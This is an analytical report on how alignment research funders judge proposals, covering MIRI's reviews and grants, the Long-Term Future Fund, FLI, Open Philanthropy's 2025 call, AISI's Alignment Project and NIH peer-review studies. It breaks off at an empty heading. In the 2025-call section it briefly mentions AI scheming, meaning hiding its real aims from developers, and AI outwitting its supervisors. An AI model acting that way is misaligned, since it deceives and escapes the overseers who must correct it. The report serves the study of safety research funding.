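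The advisers' public ratings of how promising the work was were much closer together. One adviser rated one paper "fairly typical", and the other three ratings were at or near "less promising than usual". This agreement may not show that experts can judge reasons more consistently than results, because the advisers had talked to each other, and one cited Christiano's view in support. The adviser who reviewed the paper on delayed answers also justified the low rating by the paper's thin technical contribution, so the opinion of the results had affected the opinion of the reasons. In the earlier model, this would be a correlation between the two errors.

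The advisers also had to guess some of MIRI's reasons. *Inductive Coherence*, one of the papers on mathematical probabilities, didn't mention safety, and the adviser who reviewed it gave no answer when asked how MIRI thought it related to AI risk.

### Why $500,000 and not $1.5 million

Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about the research. It struggled to choose a figure and thought one could argue for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 as the amount that best signalled its attitude, and expected to offer similar sums to some of the better academics in the field.

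| Ground for giving something | What kind of ground it is |
|---|---|
| Few people could judge the work, and it might be better than it looked | The funder's uncertainty |
| MIRI would add researchers to the field and make its approaches more varied | Reasons, though the funder's own, and about people more than problems |
| Most researchers were recent hires, a machine learning agenda had just begun, and logical induction might prove impressive | The funder's uncertainty about future results |
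| MIRI had written about the value alignment problem since 2001 | Track record |
| MIRI had helped other researchers and two organisations that Open Philanthropy supported | Track record |
| MIRI shared the funder's values and could use the money at once | Fit and feasibility |
| Its staff had given the review a lot of time, and the funder would want more | Payment for help |

MIRI received the money mostly for what it had done before and because the funder might be wrong. None of the grounds for the grant was a finding that the five results were valuable, or that MIRI had good reasons for choosing its current problems. The funder's uncertainty was itself somewhat informative, because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic.

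The item on value alignment is the most interesting for a funder of young fields. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this work, which was an early and detailed statement of a problem. In 2001 almost nobody could have counted it as a result, but by 2016 other researchers had taken the problem up, so it had become part of MIRI's track record. However, people who clearly stated problems that nobody took up don't get grants for it fifteen years later.

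### What MIRI predicted and how it replied

Before sending out the papers, Open Philanthropy's Nick Beckstead asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, to predict the reviews. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, published his answers. He gave these chances that an outside reviewer would call each paper good, middling or bad:

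| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Mostly negative |
| *Optimal Predictors* (a draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (the self-checking programs) | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressed |

He was about right on the general tone, but he underrated the paper that did best. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

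MIRI also expected lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made substantial progress. If it was right, such reviews are only weak evidence about its progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group is equally likely to have made good progress or little progress, and that a reviewer would be unenthusiastic 80% of the time if progress was good and 95% of the time if it was little. An unenthusiastic review then lowers the chance of good progress only from 50% to 46%, while an enthusiastic one raises it to 80%. The prediction was convenient for MIRI, since a group doing poor work could say the same. But Soares made it before he saw the reviews, which makes it more credible than an excuse made afterwards.

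Soares accepted many of the criticisms, including that neither of the two papers on mathematical probabilities was compelling on its own, but he cared about the relationship between them. *Inductive Coherence* gives probabilities that respect logic, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude one another don't add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* gives probabilities that respect patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of pi, a reasoner thinks a distant digit is as likely to be a 3 as a 5. The simple methods for doing each turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction, which sets probabilities like prices in a market, so that no trader with a fast strategy could make unlimited profits from a limited stake. Reviewers who scored the two papers separately couldn't see most of this. But one adviser wanted to know whether a system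 with a fixed amount of computing behaves sensibly, and that objection applies to logical induction too, because these methods only guarantee good behaviour eventually.

Soares traced most of the disagreement about priorities to two claims. He thought that making AI systems smarter than people safe would be much harder without a principled understanding of how they reason, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI came first. The exchange was useful because it identified where the two sides differed, but it also showed that the reviewers had been poorly placed to judge MIRI's reasons. One adviser had guessed at three motives for studying mathematical probabilities, and Soares replied that the guesses missed the main reason he cared.

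He partly blamed the subject. MIRI's researchers usually imagined designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for things they couldn't do even then, rather than starting from an imagined disaster and working back to a problem. They relied on mathematical intuition to choose among the problems they found. He found these intuitions very hard to pass on, and hoped that judging them would get easier as MIRI built a record of solving problems or failing to. This is close to Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell, and the opposite of premise 3, which holds that evaluators can judge reasons better than results.

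Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected to the usual way of judging results. He thought useful ideas in AI safety would have simple cores, about three paragraphs long, and that reviewers would think they could have had the ideas themselves. If he was right, the time a graduate student would need to produce a result is the wrong measure of its value. But it is hard to see how a funder could have told a simple, deep idea from a simple, shallow one.

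### The renewals

Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. For that reassessment, it would probably want a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. In October 2017 it instead gave $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum it had refused.

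Open Philanthropy gave two main explanations. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. It had also made more grants in the area since 2016, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, based on the opinions of most of its advisers, but it now had a stronger case that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

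So Open Philanthropy had mainly changed its view of one result. The machine learning agenda was not part of its explanation, and MIRI had not convinced most of the advisers that its work was relevant. A single enthusiastic review can reasonably count for a lot if most reviews are lukewarm, as in the invented example, but it counts for less if the funder has consulted many people. With the same numbers and ten independent reviewers, at least one would be enthusiastic 89% of the time after good progress and 40% of the time after little, so hearing that at least one was enthusiastic raises the chance of good progress only from 50% to 69%. Open Philanthropy had been looking for an enthusiastic reviewer, and had previously found no one comparably qualified who was comparably excited.

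In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. It saw the arguments for and against much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

### What became of the agenda

MIRI turned away from research as AI advanced. It recalled in its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that he thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. By April 2024, MIRI's top priority was communicating with the public and changing policy (*April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). The agent foundations team left at the end of June because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would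 produce significant results in time, though MIRI (2024) still called the team's work stellar. A little over a month later, one member, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had not found new funding. Other groups, such as Dovetail, still work on agent foundations.

Opinions of the research still differ. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that are now basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee thought a later research push, in 2020 and 2021, was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. When another commenter asked how MIRI could tell its successes from its failures, the employee offered impressions but no measure. The employee also defended MIRI's freedom to try things whose value it can't easily demonstrate,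 and accepted that some donors would therefore rightly give less.

The advisers' warning has held up over the first ten of their 20 years, and the AI systems that now prove major theorems were built with deep learning. In 2016, Soares did not dispute that developers would probably build advanced AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He hoped basic research could change this, but so far it hasn't. We still don't know whether he was right that such systems will be very hard to make safe. If he was, MIRI may have chosen an important problem and run out of time, which is much the same reason its leaders gave for stopping.

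The judgement of MIRI's reasons has therefore held up better so far than the judgement of its results, which looked much less secure within about a year. This gives premise 3 some support, but no one can calculate a correlation from one institute. The advisers also judged the reasons well mainly because they understood where AI was heading. They had little help from MIRI's writing, which had not made a clear case that convinced them. A funder without such advisers might have done worse, and a small funder such as the Long-Term Future Fund could hardly provide a dozen reviewers and 100 hours of an officer's time for each application.

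## How have other alignment funders chosen, from 2015 to 2026?

A year before it reviewed MIRI, Open Philanthropy helped pay for a grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. FLI ran it much as a public agency would have. After FLI held a conference on AI in January 2015, Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI set aside about $6 million for a first round. According to FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the competition was the first peer-reviewed grants programme for AI safety.

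### Peer review for a field that barely existed

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) limited the competition to research on making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI rated proposals by their expected benefit per dollar and listed eight factors without weights. Three concerned the case for the work: its intellectual merit, whether it might open new lines of research, and the chance of success multiplied by the importance of success. One concerned the team's qualifications, and the rest covered matters such as feasibility, cost and outreach. FQxI uses the same multiplication, and both funders warned that a good candidate for their money would generally be a poor one for NSF. The physicist Max Tegmark helped to found both organisations.

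Applicants first sent 300 to 500 words on why their project met these tests, with a budget and a CV that listed up to five representative publications. Publications on the proposed topic were optional, because FLI wanted to draw in researchers from other areas. Reviewers could therefore judge the quality of applicants' past work without requiring that it address a problem few people had studied.

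The Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) reports that about 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals of up to 15 pages, which outside experts reviewed and a panel ranked. Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams would share about $7 million, so roughly one applicant in eight succeeded.

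Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this. Its staff wrote in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that it was too early to know which research directions would matter, so they had hoped for a wide range of approaches. They were pleased with the panel's decisions, but they found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's poll of its reviewers had implied. FLI was raising money from them at the time, so its summary of the poll may have been generous, or two sets of capable readers may have disagreed.

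Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, joined the review panel. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that he argued for 11 proposals that probably would not have reached the second stage without him. Ten went through, and four of those won grants, nearly matching the success rate of about half among all finalists. This suggests that the first cut was noisy, but ten proposals are too few to show much, and Amodei's part in the later stages may explain some of their success.

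Eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the funding cutoff until Open Philanthropy added money. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The funder did not publish the same count for the 29 projects above the cutoff, so we can't tell whether the panel's ranking predicted progress.

Open Philanthropy also became somewhat more worried about researchers who present their proposals as relevant to AI safety and then do what they would have done anyway. It was reporting an impression rather than a count, but any funder that screens applicants on a few hundred words about relevance faces this danger. A researcher in a neighbouring field can write those words sincerely and still choose the same problems as before.

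FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was underrepresented among the winners.

### What persuaded the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund had no formal outside review. A handful of managers, most with other jobs, voted separately on applications and then discussed them, and the manager most in favour of a grant usually wrote the explanation. The new team made four grants totalling $95,500 in a hurried first round, reported in the fund's *November 2018* (2018). In the next round, reported in *April 2019* (2019), it gave $875,150 to 21 people and organisations. Oliver Habryka, who wrote most of the explanations, said some of the grants had more publicly defensible arguments, but he had tried to give the ones that actually drove his decisions.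 That makes the fund's reports from 2019 and 2020 unusually good evidence of how alignment grantmakers decide.

Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on impact measures, received $30,000 in the April round. Impact measures are ways to stop an AI agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Turner's idea was to penalise any action that changes how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. If an agent were told to make paperclips, the penalty for buying a box of wire would be small, but the penalty for taking over a steel mill would be large because the mill would make the agent much better at many other things.

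Habryka was excited by how Turner worked. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them in public, started on open problems long before covering all the background, written up his ideas clearly and asked for criticism early. But Habryka thought it very unlikely that impact measures would lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment, and he asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of the research direction. He would not have recommended the grant, or would have recommended less money, if researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work.

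Habryka would probably have turned Turner down if he had scored only Turner's choice of problem, but he also treated clear reasoning and writing as evidence about the person. In January 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner another $30,000. Habryka explained in the fund's *September 2020* (2020) that he was still sceptical of impact measures but substantially more open to them, partly because of what Turner had since produced. He also praised Turner's effort to make his ideas easy to understand.

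Three other grants of $30,000 in the April round went to independent researchers doing "deconfusion", which means making a muddled concept clear enough to reason about. Nikhil Kunapuli wanted to learn about safe exploration from ecosystems, which survive most mutations despite their complexity. Anand Srinivasan wanted to let researchers prove what a given AI system can and can't represent internally. AlphaGo, for example, can represent only patterns on a Go board and the moves ahead, which can't express a plan for a malicious takeover. David Girardo was looking for the basic elements needed to represent layers of abstraction.

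Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended all three, gave nearly the same reasons each time. He thought the research directions were promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the researcher. MIRI's researchers would assess the work afterwards, and one of them had also recommended Girardo to Zhu.

Zhu gave very different motivations for the three projects. He explained Srinivasan's most fully, writing that developers rely on intuition to decide which systems are safe, that competition tempts them to be lenient, and that a proof would leave less room for leniency. For Girardo's, Zhu listed the branches of mathematics Girardo would draw on but didn't say what obstacle Girardo hoped to remove. All three projects received the same amount. Zhu had also co-founded a company with Srinivasan and knew well how Srinivasan thought, an advantage that a stranger with the same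 proposal would not have had.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, who was developing a mathematical theory of alignment based on learning theory, the study of what a learner can be guaranteed to work out from limited data. This grant excited him more than any other in the round, though he admitted that he did not fully understand her agenda. He relied mostly on references from researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and elsewhere, who were strongly positive. Almost all of them agreed that her agenda was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the most promising direction. Habryka also knew some of her earlier research and her critiques of other people's research.

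A manager who can't follow the mathematics is probably right to ask someone who can, but the fund kept asking the same small community. MIRI researchers also vouched for Girardo and for Alexander Siegenfeld, a physicist who received $20,000, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019). In the same round, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel got $30,000, partly because MIRI had offered him an internship. If people at MIRI were wrong about which problems matter, these references would all be wrong for the same reason, so a fifth enthusiastic reference adds much less evidence than the first.

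### How often did written reasons decide?

The clearest case is a grant of up to $150,000 to Richard Ngo, who later argued against numerical metrics for alignment auditing. He wanted to spend a doctorate on the analogy between the development of human intelligence and of advanced AI. In his application he argued that most beliefs about future AI systems, such as the belief that they will pursue large-scale goals, come from loose comparisons with humans, and that early arguments for the danger of AI had misapplied formal ideas such as utility maximisation. He expected cognitive science and evolution to supply concepts that were less precise but more useful for predicting what AI systems would do. He also pointed out that many safety researchers thought the hardest problem was inner alignment, which is whether a trained system ends up with the goals its developers were training for, and that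 the field had had no term for it until very recently.

Asya Bergal, the manager responsible, quoted this argument and wrote that she agreed with it. It includes a goal, an obstacle and a link between them, but no way to tell if Ngo had picked the wrong problem. Bergal also mentioned his degrees and said that an earlier report of his was the best account she knew of why advanced AI might be an existential threat.

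Ngo's grant was an exception. In its reports on grants from March 2019 to November 2020, the fund explained 19 grants to named people for work on alignment itself, excluding training, events, forecasting and strategy. In 15 of the 19 explanations, the manager cites someone else's good opinion of the applicant or the work. Ngo's is the only one in which the manager quotes the applicant's case for the problem and explicitly agrees with it. Written reasons may have mattered more than this suggests, because some of the explanations are only a few lines long and the fund did not publish its rejections. It could have rejected applications with weak cases before anyone asked for references.

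In conceptual research, it can be hard to tell reasons from results. The earlier report that impressed Bergal was an argument about which problems matter. Habryka (2019) gave similar grounds for a $30,000 grant to John Wentworth, who wanted to build a theory of abstraction. Wentworth had strong testimonials, but he had also posted his ideas on the AI Alignment Forum, where several leading researchers had discussed them and commented favourably. Those posts were his track record, and anyone could read them to see how he reasoned. A young researcher without connections can build up this kind of evidence in public, unlike a good conversation with a fund manager.

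The fund looked for more conventional evidence when it considered MIRI. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), Helen Toner called MIRI hard to evaluate, partly because the case for its research depended on guesses about how AI would develop and MIRI had decided to keep much of the work private. She recommended $100,000 anyway, citing the team's record, some recent hires, and *The Journal of Philosophy*'s acceptance of a MIRI paper on decision theory. The journal's referees could tell that the paper was good philosophy, but they did not judge whether it would help make AI safe.

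### How the early grants turned out

In 2021 Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher who had himself received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, checked what had become of its November 2018 and April 2019 grants. His method, described in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, was deliberately quick. He searched Google and two discussion forums for each grantee and compared what he found with what the fund might have expected. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest.

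| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, and the outcomes of six were unclear. The success rate is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere put it at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money that went to the eleven. He was disappointed at first but thought this might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. He followed up on some of the people with little public output and found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so missing information was not a reliable sign of failure.

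It seemed to Sempere that grantees did significantly better when they had already done the kind of work they applied to do. He suggested that people work on something unpaid, show that they can do it and later get paid for it, though he noted that this model has drawbacks. This is weak evidence for rewarding track record, though it comes from a funder that works mostly in unsettled fields. Sempere was the only judge, gave no figures for the comparison and used mostly public information, which probably favours people who already had a website or an audience.

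It is also weak evidence about research. Only four of the 21 grants in April 2019 went to individuals for technical alignment work (Turner, Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo). The rest went to things like workshops, forecasting platforms, career changes and established organisations. Past experience is probably a better guide to whether someone can run a workshop than to whether they will choose a good research problem.

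Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, to spare people who had taken sensible risks, so outsiders can't compare Zhu's three grants with Turner's. One of the two covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but said its value probably depended on whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or some wider change, which was hard to measure.

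The Long-Term Future Fund explained its grants less often as it made more of them. Bergal (2023) reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 from 878 in the year to March 2023. After becoming chair in 2021, she stopped requiring detailed public reports because the managers were overwhelmed and she thought making good grants mattered more than adding to public knowledge. By then a single manager looked at most applications, and Bergal often gave the second opinion. In a comment on her post, a former manager was sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

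### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy took a more structured approach when it set out to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. Under its *Request for Proposals* (2025), applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which the funder aimed to answer within two weeks. It then asked promising applicants for their plans, timeline and budget. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Three hundred words are enough for a full stated motivation, since the invented proposal about unproved mathematical statements has all four parts in fewer than 200.

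The funder also published its own motivations. It was worried about AI agents near human level that develop goals their developers did not intend, and about safety techniques that stop working once AI systems can outwit the people supervising them. It warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to these concerns. Publishing the concerns helps newcomers, who no longer have to guess what the funder cares about. But it also gives every applicant the goal and much of the obstacle, so their motivations now differ only in how they link the obstacle to their own project. A reviewer who gives credit for the whole motivation will partly be crediting applicants for reasoning the funder supplied.

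Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and marked its favourites. It set a high bar for three others: designing more transparent kinds of language model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It advised applicants who were considering several areas to avoid these three. Applicants with a new approach to aligning superintelligence also had to explain how they would prevent or limit scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers.

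The second and third of these areas are among the most pre-paradigmatic parts of alignment, so the argument for rewarding clear reasons should apply best to them. But Open Philanthropy was more cautious there. It said it was extremely challenging to reason well about the risks of such systems, or about which research approaches to them show the most promise. It also said that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew. Funders who doubt that anyone can reason well about a subject are unlikely to trust themselves to judge an applicant's reasons, which counts against premise 3 for the kind of work it is supposed to help.

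The funder was still interested in some theoretical work. One of its favourite topics was using the structure of a model's internal activity to estimate the probability of misbehaviour too rare to catch by sampling. That is a hard theoretical problem with a fairly clear test. In an earlier version of the call, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy noted that fundamental pre-paradigmatic research often takes many years or even decades to produce useful techniques, but thought there might still be time for it to matter.

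A commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a post about the call, regretted that the call put so little emphasis on alignment itself. The commenter counted one directly relevant area and did not expect much from the area for new approaches to superintelligence.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a group of other funders. In AISI's *How to apply*, it gave five criteria without weights:

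- relevance, including a well-defined problem and an explanation of the gap the work would fill;
- feasibility, including the risks to the project and how the team would handle them;
- innovation beyond incremental improvements;
- actionability, meaning tangible outputs and a route to practical use;
- the team's expertise and track record, and whether its budget is reasonable.

Like the physics agencies, AISI did not ask what would show that the applicant had chosen the wrong problem. The winners included projects in mathematics, learning theory and economics, although AISI's actionability criterion might seem to exclude very abstract work.

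More than 800 people or teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied, according to AISI. It shortlisted 101 of them, about one in eight, and funded 60. Most of the selection therefore happened on the short expressions of interest, for which AISI's timetable allowed one week. The fund had £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI had planned to announce its decisions in November 2025, but the first awards came on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

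Unusually, AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor between the two stages, who was to spend about four weeks helping to improve the proposal. Applicants refined their budgets, plans and theory of change (also called a theory of impact). A panel independent of the sponsors then judged the final versions.

This coaching partly answers Polanyi's worry about scientists who sense good problems but explain them badly, since the sponsor can help them explain their reasons. It also makes the proposal a less reliable sign of the applicant's own judgement, because the panel can't easily tell which ideas came from the sponsor. That matters little if the aim is to fund good projects, but more if the funder, as Canada's NSERC can do, treats a well-argued proposal as evidence that the applicant will keep choosing well after the plan changes.

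AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and checks at the end whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. Results therefore count for more as a project goes on. In February 2026 the UK government expected a second round that summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026 and that other academic grant programmes would follow.

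The first round could still help test the case for rewarding clearly stated reasons. AISI has about a hundred proposals both as first written and after coaching, and it will eventually have final reports on 60 of the projects. Readers who did not know the outcomes could score both versions. If scores for the coached versions predicted the outcomes better, clearer reasons would have made the projects easier to judge; if worse, the coaching would mainly have made the proposals look more alike.

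## Can reviewers predict which research will succeed?

The best evidence comes from medicine, where funders give large numbers of similar grants, keep the reviewers' scores and can trace which papers each grant paid for. Researchers can therefore compare a proposal's scores with its results years later. Predictive validity is how closely the two match. It is usually reported as a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the scores don't help predict the results. A small alignment funder such as the Long-Term Future Fund could hardly do the same, because it makes only a few hundred varied grants a year and has no common measure of success.

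### Following only the winners

Even a medical funder sees what happens only to the projects it pays for, which makes its reviewers look worse than they are. Suppose a panel ranks ten proposals, someone pays for all ten, and years later everybody agrees on which were worth most:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
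| Ranking by later value | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.90, so the panel is excellent. But if the funder had money for only four projects, nobody could follow the other six, and the correlation among the panel's top four is 0. The panel correctly identified the weaker proposals, but those proposals are missing from the data.

A test's correlation with success can be weaker when measured only among the top scorers, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives an example from the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who developed a test to predict which applicants would complete pilot training. Its correlation with success was 0.64 across all applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores.

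The same thing would happen in the invented pre-paradigmatic field from earlier, where reviewers' scores for reasons correlated with true value at 0.58 and their scores for results at 0.45. If a funder could follow up only the top-scored tenth of applicants on each measure, it would find correlations of about 0.28 for reasons and 0.20 for results.

Lindner and Nakamura examined how severe the problem is at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. They worked for the NIH office that manages most of its reviews, so they had an interest in defending those reviews. Of 39,337 new applications from 2007 and 2008, NIH funded 17.4%, and 97% of the funded ones had scores in the best 30%. About 15% of the funded applications would have been rejected if NIH had followed the scores strictly, but staff chose them because they saw promise in them. Staff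 also negotiate improvements before a project starts. Both practices make poor scores look less informative than they were. But funded projects with worse scores also had their budgets and durations cut more, which could make them produce fewer papers whatever their merit, and so make the scores look more informative.

### What became of 130,000 medical grants

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test in 2015. They took 137,215 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008 and counted the papers each produced within five years, the citations to those papers, and related patents. They measured reviewers' opinions by each grant's percentile score, the share of applications to the same committee that were rated as highly or higher, so a low score is good.

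Older grants had more time to collect citations, and researchers in some fields cite more than others. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, had about 20% fewer citations. Some of that gap could come from reviewers favouring successful applicants, who would have done well anyway. When Li and Agha also controlled for each applicant's earlier papers and the citations to them, the gap shrank to 15%. It stayed at 15% after they also controlled for career stage, previous grants, university and gender.

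So reviewers seem to have learned something from the applications that they could not have got from the applicant's record. That supports reading proposals and not just CVs, but it doesn't show which part of the proposal helped. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, studied over 123,700 NIH applications and found that the score for approach, meaning the research plan, was the main predictor of the overall score, ahead of the score for significance. Much of what the reviewers added may therefore have been a judgement of whether the plan would work, rather than of whether the applicant had a good reason for choosing the problem.

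Li and Agha found that the reviewers were best at identifying big successes. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% and 16% fewer in the most-cited 5%. After accounting for applicants' records, the scores didn't help screen out grants that would lead to little-cited papers. In *What does peer review know?*, a review of this research, Clancy points out that the reviewers were only modestly successful even at identifying the top papers. A proposal with the best score was about twice as likely to produce a paper in the most-cited 0.1% as one at the tenth percentile. He thinks that with very accurate reviewers, it might have been about ten times as likely.

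Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-examined the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one random grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations at all. Only grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than all those with worse scores.

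The two findings are compatible. Grants with the same score differ so much in their citations (the median grant in Li and Agha's data had 116, the average grant 291) that even if average citations really do differ between scores, a funder can predict little about any one grant. Fang and colleagues also studied a narrower range of scores. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.09 between score and citations within that range, which would correspond to about 0.19 across all applicants if both followed bell curves. Citations don't, so the correction is rough, but it suggests that reviewers predicted citations about twice as well as the lower figure implies, though still not very well.

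Clancy prefers Li and Agha's analysis, mainly because they modelled percentage differences in citations, which suits such lopsided data better than raw counts. The science blog Nintil also rejects one of Fang and colleagues' explanations for the disagreement, that Li and Agha had included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today. Judging by Li and Agha's charts, the relationship also holds among the well-scored grants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) accepts both results and interprets them to mean that reviewers can recognise the top 2% and the clearly weak applications, but cannot rank those in between, where most funders have to draw the line. It adds that the top 2% may do well partly because prestigious applicants attract both good scores and citations.

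In 2009, the US government's stimulus package gave NIH $1.7 billion, which it used to fund projects it would normally have rejected. Researchers could then compare these projects with the ones NIH normally funds. According to Clancy, Hyunwoo Park and colleagues found that the normally funded projects produced 13% more publications and had a 7% chance of producing one of the most-cited papers, against 4% for the stimulus projects. However, the stimulus grants usually lasted only two years, which may explain some of the difference.

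### Are finished papers easier to judge?

If reviewers judged finished work much more accurately than plans, a funder would have a good reason to rely on results. Journals offer a test that is less limited to accepted work, because authors usually publish rejected papers elsewhere. Clancy describes a study in which David Card and Stefano DellaVigna followed about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Papers with better reviews earned more citations, even among those the journals rejected. In a much smaller study of 139 papers that had gone to reviewers at three medical journals, the link between reviews and citations was weak. The three journals had rejected the 14 papers that became the most cited.

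In sociology, a less settled field than either, Misha Teplitskiy and Von Bakanic found no significant relationship between reviews and later citations for 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. The articles had all been accepted, so the range was narrow again. They also read a sample of the reviews, and found that only about 20% of the positive comments and 6% of the negative ones concerned the choice of topic. The reviewers, who were specialists judging results, mostly wrote about the argument and its flaws or gave a general impression.

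### Citations when nobody agrees what success is

All of these tests measure success by citations, which is questionable even in medicine. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often choose citations to support their own case, that exciting positive results attract more citations than careful null ones, and that some papers with over 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong. Still, medical researchers broadly agree on what a citation should indicate, such as a finding others can use, and they can partly check this against patents or new treatments.

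In a pre-paradigmatic field, people disagree about what a good finding would be, so citations mostly show how many others are working on the same thing, as they did for the papers on the 750 GeV fluctuation. Good work can also take years to attract citations, as Bell's theorem did.

Reviewers and the people who cite the work also come from the same community, so scores may match citations because the two groups share tastes. Suppose a reviewer's score is how fashionable the topic is plus some random error, and later citations are the same fashion plus an independent random error. If the fashion and the two errors all vary by the same amount, scores and citations will correlate at 0.5. That is far higher than anything in the NIH data, even though neither scores nor citations in this example depend on the work's value. Conversely, if citations followed only fashion, reviewers who knew exactly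 which projects mattered would seem unable to predict success.

So a citation study in agent foundations, for example, could not show whether reviewers there are good or bad. That would require a measure that people accept for independent reasons, such as a later consensus among rival schools, or whether the research helped solve safety problems in real AI systems. Until such a measure exists, funders of these fields can only tell whether reviewers agree with one another.

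### Do reviewers agree?

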